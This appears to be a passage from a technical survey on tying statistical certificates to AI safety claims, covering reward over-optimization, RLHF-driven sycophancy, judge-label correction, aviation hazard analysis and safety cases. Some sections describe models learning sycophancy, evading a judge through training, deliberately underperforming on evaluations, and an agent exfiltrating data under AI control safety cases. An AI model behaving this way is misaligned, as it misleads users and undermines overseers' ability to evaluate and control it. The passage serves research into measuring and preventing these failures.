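To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 57.1% for M. The experiment therefore barely distinguishes the two logarithmic formulas. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

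The KL divergence from the reference model can also limit harm directly, whatever the reward model measures. Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's replies are harmful. If the trained model has an average divergence of 0.1, at most 3.7% of its replies can be harmful, because a larger change in that share would by itself require more divergence. The limit rises to 22% at a divergence of 1 and to about 100% at 6.9. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers produces a divergence of about 5.9, so the limit is useful only when training changes the model slightly. It also requires a reliable estimate of how often the reference model's replies are harmful.

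In both experiments, the gold model's choices are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not capture an additional source of over-optimization in real training, the mismatch between labels and human intent.

### More accurate reward models can train worse language models

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it prefers the same answer as people do. Accuracy would be an incomplete measure even if people's choices were perfect. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares eight strong reward models whose accuracy on its test ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%. After reinforcement learning, the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the one trained with the least accurate reward model scored highest.

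One explanation, from Razin and colleagues, is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. A reward model that gives three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 has the same accuracy as one that gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, but it provides a much weaker training signal. They prove that the minimum training time grows as the variance of the scores shrinks, rising about tenfold for a thousandfold drop in variance. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights, training on a less accurate reward model sometimes led to better results than training on the true reward.

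A reward model can also choose correctly for bad reasons. Some reward models write an explanation before they choose, and *R-Align* (2026) finds that the accuracy of their choices only weakly predicts the quality of the language models they train. A score that also counts the explanations correlated with that quality at 0.947 on one benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that a test built around individual users' preferences predicts the results of training better than other benchmarks do. A tight bound on a reward model's accuracy would therefore be a poor guide for choosing a reward model.

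### Learning to agree with the user

Models trained on human preferences can learn sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how training strengthens a preference for agreement. For a given prompt, sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/λ) than correcting ones, where r is an answer's reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimization. With light optimization, comparing the two average rewards is enough to predict whether sycophancy rises. With strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make it rise even if correcting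 answers have the higher average reward.

For example, suppose the reference model endorses a false belief in 30% of its replies, and people prefer the endorsement to a correction 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the endorsement's reward exceeds the correction's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5^(1/λ).

| Weight of the KL penalty, λ | Replies that endorse the false belief |
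|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

In this example, the reward model reproduces people's choices exactly and training finds the best policy for the objective, yet a 60 to 40 preference still becomes near-certain agreement with a false belief. Best-of-10 selection would have almost the same effect, because 97% of sets of ten answers include at least one that endorses the belief, and the reward model always picks such an answer.

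Shapira and colleagues tested their account on several models and datasets, in some cases after deliberately adding bias. Rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the difference in rewards predicted which way behaviour changed. Training has little effect when the reference model gives nearly the same answer whatever the user believes, because there are then few agreeing answers to reinforce.

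They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the reference model. To apply it only where agreement is a mistake, developers need to know which user beliefs are false, and the preference data do not contain that information.

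## Ways to connect a certified loss to a safety claim

Designers must get the information that the training data lack from another source. They can pay for better labels on a small sample, choose a loss that measures the harm itself, work out how a model's errors would lead to an accident, or argue that a test is a good stand-in for the danger.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Suppose at most 5% of a chatbot's replies are allowed to be harmful, and a judge flags 4.5%. The chatbot could still exceed the limit, because the judge may have missed some harmful replies. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such mistakes with two sets of replies from the same model. The judge labels a large set, and both the judge and people label a small one.

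The small set gives estimates of the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless replies that it flags. If a share R of all replies is harmful, then

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · R

Suppose the TPR is 0.6 and the FPR is 0.01. If the flagged rate is 4.5%, R is 0.035/0.59, or about 5.9%, so the chatbot exceeds the 5% limit. The corrected pass mark is 3.95%, the flagged rate of a chatbot with exactly 5% harmful replies.

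The equation holds for any pattern of judge errors, as long as the TPR and FPR are the judge's rates on the replies under test. The earlier formula for random label errors is the special case in which the TPR is 1 − ρ and the FPR is ρ.

The tester also needs a margin, because all the rates come from samples. Let α be the limit and α′ the corrected pass mark. For a 5% chance of certifying a chatbot that is exactly at the limit, the final pass mark is

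α′ − 1.645 · √( α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n_1 + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n_0 )

Here n_J is the number of replies in the large set, and n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of harmful and harmless replies in the small one. Suppose people label 1,060 replies and call 60 of them harmful. The judge flags 36 of those 60, and 10 of the 1,000 harmless ones.

| What the tester knows about the judge | Replies in the large set | Final pass mark | True harm rate with an even chance of passing |
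|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but assumes it is always right (no margin) | any number | 5.00% | 6.8% |
| Both rates exactly | 10,000 | 3.63% | 4.5% |
| Estimates from 1,060 human labels | 10,000 | 3.17% | 3.7% |
| Estimates from 1,060 human labels | 1,000,000 | 3.23% | 3.8% |

Having the judge label a million replies instead of 10,000 hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small set. Feng and colleagues prove that, when the large set is big enough, a tester who has to estimate the judge's rates always rejects more safe models than an oracle, a tester who knows the rates exactly. They call this difference the oracle gap.

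The tester would do better to ignore this judge. A test that uses only the 1,060 human labels gives a chatbot with a true rate of 3.9% an even chance of passing, at the same 5% risk of a false certificate. If the judge caught 90% of harmful replies instead of 60%, a chatbot with a true rate of 4.2% would have an even chance of passing the corrected test, and the judge would be worth using. Feng and colleagues give the exact condition a judge has to meet. A high TPR can make up for some false alarms, but the judge has to be better when the model under test is very safe.

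The experiments covered small models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and the chatbot Alpaca-7B on SafeRLHF, a collection of replies with human safety labels. The tests kept false certificates to about the intended 5%. No practical method matched the oracle, but with a reliable judge, the corrected test certified safe models considerably more often than a test using only human labels. With weaker judges, it could do worse.

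Small human-labelled sets can still mislead. In one example, a classifier mislabelled 41% of comments when the limit was 30%. In one set of 25 comments, the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 that the classifier had labelled correctly. This made false alarms look so common that the corrected test's pass mark rose far above the limit, and the classifier passed. With a different 25 comments, the corrected test gave the right answer, but the human-only test gave the wrong one because only three of the 25 happened to be classifier errors.

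The 5% risk is approximate. The theorem adds terms that shrink only as the sets grow, and the margin relies on a normal approximation that is poor for rare events. If the small set contains five harmful replies and the judge flags all five, the estimated TPR is 100% and the TPR term in the margin is zero. But a judge that catches only 60% of harmful replies would flag all five about 8% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper–Pearson intervals for such cases.

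### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses the same two sets without estimating either of the judge's rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's labels on the small one:

estimate = (flagged rate, large set) + (human rate − flagged rate, small set)

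In the example, people called 5.7% of the small set harmful and the judge flagged 4.3%, so the judge's rate was about 1.3 percentage points too low. Adding this to 4.5% gives an estimate of 5.8%.

The prediction-powered estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the human labels alone and 0.9 for the estimate based on TPR and FPR. Prediction-powered inference helps even with this mediocre judge because it also uses the human labels to estimate how common harm is. The correction based on TPR and FPR uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates.

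Feng and colleagues also found that prediction-powered methods usually certified more safe models than their own test did, but they prefer to model the judge because its error rates help testers choose and improve it. Here the rates show that the judge mostly errs by missing harm, so a tester might rewrite its instructions or replace it. A tester who only needs a number has little reason to give up the extra precision of prediction-powered methods.

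### When a correction stops working

Both methods need human labels on replies from the same source as the large set. A judge's error rates depend on the replies it judges, so rates measured on one model's replies may not hold for another's. Suppose a judge catches 90% of blatant harm and 30% of subtle harm. Its TPR is 60% when the two are equally common and 30% when all the harm is subtle.

Training a chatbot against the judge can cause this change, because it rewards harm that the judge misses. If the TPR falls to 30% and the FPR stays at 1%, a chatbot with 6.9% harmful replies has a flagged rate of only 3.0%, so it would pass the old mark of 3.17%. To prevent this, developers need fresh human labels after each round of training. This makes the correction more expensive, but people still don't have to label every reply.

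Human labels can be wrong as well. If people miss one in five harmful replies and never flag a harmless one, a chatbot that meets the 5% limit by their labels could have a true rate of harmful replies as high as 6.25%. Feng and colleagues warn against confusing statistical validity with "objective moral correctness" and list disagreement among annotators as an open problem for tasks such as safety.

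The correction therefore replaces the judge's verdict with a more expensive one. This is a real gain when the new verdict comes from a chemist who has checked whether instructions would work, but a much smaller one when it comes from a crowdworker who reads the same text as the judge and falls for the same tricks.

### Losses that record the harm itself

Instruments can record some harms directly, so nobody has to judge the output. For example, a developer of self-driving cars can set the loss to 1 if a car collides with something during a trip and 0 otherwise. R_meas is then almost the same as R_prop. The remaining specification gap comes from missing records and borderline cases, such as whether a scrape in a car park counts.

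Serious harm is rare, so bounding its rate takes a very large sample. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A major change to the software during that time could make the earlier miles irrelevant.

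Direct measures of safety often yield too few events within a given budget. Developers can get results sooner by counting more frequent events, such as hard braking or collisions in a simulator, but these proxies bring back a specification gap. A car might brake hard less often because it anticipates danger better, or because it fails to notice pedestrians.

A loss that records harm after the fact also does not prevent the first serious accident. Standard learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from mistakes, and many of its algorithms work by trying everything. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can instead ask a mentor what to do. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it throughout.

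The product makes the goal much stricter than a low average error. If a machine avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% each day, its average payoff would look excellent, but it would have only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 days.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help in a constant share of rounds or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. They also show that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, their algorithm asks for help less and less often, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

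The algorithm learns to imitate the mentor and asks for help before taking an action it has not seen the mentor take in a similar situation. Its guarantee is about catastrophe itself, so no one has to interpret a low value of a separate proxy loss.

But the theorem requires a measure of distance between situations, and it assumes that copying the mentor's action from a nearby situation adds a risk at most proportional to that distance. If the chosen measure puts a picture of an empty road close to one with a child on a crossing, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with certified digit classifiers. The theorem also uses the mentor as the standard, so a learner that matches a careless mentor satisfies it.

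### How aviation uses an error rate

Aviation engineers assess safety with a hazard analysis rather than a single loss. They list the ways a whole system can fail and grade the severity of each, and more severe failures have to be less probable. They then work out how much each component contributes to each failure.

Ordinary software has no failure probability of its own in this calculation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random. For software, regulators rely on a rigorous development process to keep errors rare enough. A trained network needs different treatment because it will give some wrong answers however carefully people develop it.

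Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using generalization bounds on a network's error rate in safety verification. Developers would calculate what the bound implies for each hazard and compare the result with a tolerable hazard rate. If the bound was too high, they would collect more data and train again. The paper describes a plan rather than a finished system, and Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that one of the better bounds for deep networks still exceeded the measured error by orders of magnitude.

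*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. The report comes from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. The system advises the pilots, who remain responsible for avoiding other aircraft.

The severity of a failure depends on what happens outside the network. If the system stops working and warns the crew, the failure is minor, because the pilots know they have to look for traffic themselves. If it gives no warning, the failure is major, and it becomes hazardous if another aircraft is on a threatening course.

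A calculation with invented figures shows how an error rate enters a hazard rate. Suppose a threatening aircraft appears once in 1,000 flight hours, the network misses it with a certified probability of at most 5%, and the crew then fail to see it in time in 10% of cases. The rate of undetected threats is at most

0.001 · 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.000005 per flight hour

Under European guidance for large aeroplanes, hazardous failures should occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. The rate in the example is 50 times too high, so the share of threatening aircraft the network misses must fall from 5% to at most 0.1%.

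The required error rate determines how much data the developers need. A held-out test could establish a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence with about 3,000 independent encounters and no misses. The finite bound for a network with a 1,000-bit description would need about 348 million encounters, even if the network missed none of them. (A tighter bound for models with no errors on the sample would need about 700,000.)

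### What the multiplication leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the crew's mistakes are unrelated to the network's. But an aircraft that blends into the background is hard for both to see. If the crew miss half the aircraft that the network misses, the hazard rate is five times what multiplying gives. EASA asks developers who use duplicate components to check that their errors are uncorrelated, and the same check makes sense for a network and a pilot.

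The network's own errors may also be correlated over time. Suppose the network is certified to miss an aircraft in at most 5% of single images, and the system fails to alert only if the network misses the aircraft in ten images in a row. If the errors are independent, the system fails in at most about one in 10 trillion sequences. If the network keeps missing the same aircraft because training included few like it, the system can fail in up to 5% of sequences. The certificate for single images is compatible with both rates. Cima and colleagues therefore treat the relation between successive errors as something developers have to test.

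A network with a low average error can also be dangerous in some conditions. Suppose a network misses 1% of aircraft on average. If clear conditions account for 95% of cases and it misses 0.1% of aircraft in them, it misses about 18% in the rest. EASA notes that generalization bounds concern averages, and asks developers to look for conditions where errors are unusually common. Developers can then restrict the system's use in those conditions or add another safeguard.

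A simple monitor can take over when the network makes a mistake, and this works when the monitor's task is easy. Satellite positioning can detect that a taxiing plane has left the runway centreline, for example, and the brakes can stop it. But Cima and colleagues point out that recognizing every dangerous aircraft in the sky may be as hard for a monitor as for the network, and that stopping is not always safe, for instance on an active runway. A monitor that can reliably tell good outputs from bad ones, such as a perfect judge of harmful replies, has to solve much of the original problem.

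### How EASA chooses what to measure

EASA's concept paper outlines a method that begins with the component's inputs, outputs and possible failures. Developers then choose error measures that correspond to those failures and set thresholds that would meet the safety objectives. They calculate a generalization bound only after these steps, and use it to add a margin to the performance requirements. Finally, they work out how the resulting failure probabilities affect the rest of the system, where other processing may correct some errors.

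Starting the analysis from the danger of collision matters for the specification gap because it gives developers a reason to count nearby threats separately. A loss that counts every missed aircraft equally would let a network compensate for missing nearby planes by detecting more of the distant ones. EASA allows developers to estimate the error in operation from the sample error and the generalization gap, provided the sample error is "defined in a meaningful and practical way". To meet that condition, developers can draw on knowledge of how aircraft collide, but not on generalization theory.

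EASA says in its concept paper that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research. At first, it would accept machine-learning components only outside the most critical assurance levels, which apply where an error could contribute to the worst failures. It also asks developers to decide in advance which data to record in service, so that they can detect a loss of performance and check whether their assumptions still hold.

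These ideas are now entering regulation. EASA published a first proposal for detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). In its lists of questions, EASA asks applicants how the validation evidence connects to the safety assessment. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. A new draft of the concept paper, released in June, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human supervision.

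Hazard analysis works well for a traffic detector because engineers know what a collision is and can list most of the events that lead to one. A general-purpose chatbot has millions of users with different aims, and no accident record covers everything they might do with it. Its developers can still list ways it might cause serious harm, but they have to justify the list and the tests they base on it.

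### Proxy tasks in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a possible one for a language model that could help with cyberattacks. It breaks the main claim, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, into smaller claims that evidence can support.

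Developers first describe risk models, which are accounts of who might use the AI model to cause harm and what that harm would be. They derive proxy tasks from each risk model that testers can safely run, such as breaking into a simulated network. They then decide what tools and help the AI model will have during the test. If the AI model fails the tasks, the developers argue that it could not make the real attack possible either.

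This argument requires only that a model capable of enabling the real attack would also pass the proxy task. It does not matter if some harmless models pass too. Failing a simplified test with weak defences may therefore be good evidence that a model is safe, even if the test is a poor measure of hacking skill. A test harder than the real attack would be useless for this purpose, since a dangerous model might fail it.

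For example, suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and 95% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones would pass the proxy task. A model that fails then has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous. If only 60% of dangerous models would pass, the chance is 5.3%. Running the test more often reduces the sampling error in a model's score, but it does not show whether 95% or 60% is right. The developers have to argue for one from knowledge of real attacks.

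A certificate for the failure rate on the proxy tasks doesn't rule out several problems that would undermine the safety claim. The testers may use worse prompts or tools than an attacker would, or the model may deliberately underperform. A real attacker might need the model for only one difficult step, in which case a test of the whole attack would be misleading. The list of risk models may also be incomplete.

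As models improve, they pass more of the proxy tasks, and developers can no longer argue that a model is incapable of harm. They may instead argue that safeguards would prevent harm. Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, consider an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to send out confidential data. A red team tries to defeat the safeguards by building versions of the model that attempt to steal data in an imitation of the company's systems.

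The case depends on three claims about this experiment: the red team brings out the model's full ability to steal data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the experiment, and the developers extrapolate cautiously from the measured results. The experiment can produce a precise rate of successful theft in the imitation, and all three claims concern whether that rate is at least as high as the real one.

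These claims are similar to the assumptions that made earlier limits on R_prop possible, except that people have to assess the claims without a formula. Writing out each claim separately lets a critic attack it and a developer design an experiment to test it. For instance, an independent red team could try to beat the first team's theft rate. If it succeeds easily, the first claim is false.

### What construct validity demands

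Long before AI developers, psychologists faced the same problem in measuring traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea of construct validity, which is the extent to which a test's scores reflect the trait it is supposed to measure. No single comparison can establish this when there is no perfect measure to compare with, so researchers check several predictions that should hold if the scores reflect the trait.

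Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply these checks to computer systems. For a test of harmful replies, the developers would first have to say what they count as harm and show that the test covers its main forms. Scores should agree with other credible measures, such as specialists' verdicts, and should not depend on irrelevant features, such as how politely the model writes. They should also predict later events, such as serious incidents. If chatbots with better scores cause as many of these incidents as those with worse scores, something is wrong with the test or its interpretation.

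Checking a model against the property designers want can reveal failures that its measured loss misses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that selected American patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's treatment costs as a proxy for how much care they needed. These predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

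The researchers found the disparity by comparing the scores with other evidence of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A modest amount of health data exposed the fault, which more cost records would not have done.

Benchmarks for language models often lack this kind of support. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them from leading conferences, with the help of 29 experts. About half were meant to measure an abstract concept whose definition was unclear or disputed. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, which means choosing test items because they are easy to obtain. For example, a benchmark might reuse problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such problems tend to use numbers that make the arithmetic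 easy, so the results may be weak evidence of how well a model handles harder numbers.

Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. For the others, readers couldn't tell how much of a difference in scores was due to chance, which is the part of the problem that statistics can solve. The review makes eight recommendations, including defining the concept being measured, choosing tasks that represent it, and justifying the claim that the benchmark measures it.

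These demands are easier to meet for some properties than for others. Developers of a programming benchmark can compare its scores with maintainers' decisions, as METR did, and revise the tests when the two disagree. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no such outcomes to compare with. Developers can check a test's coverage and compare it with expert opinion or smaller incidents, but they have to argue that this evidence applies to the event they want to prevent.
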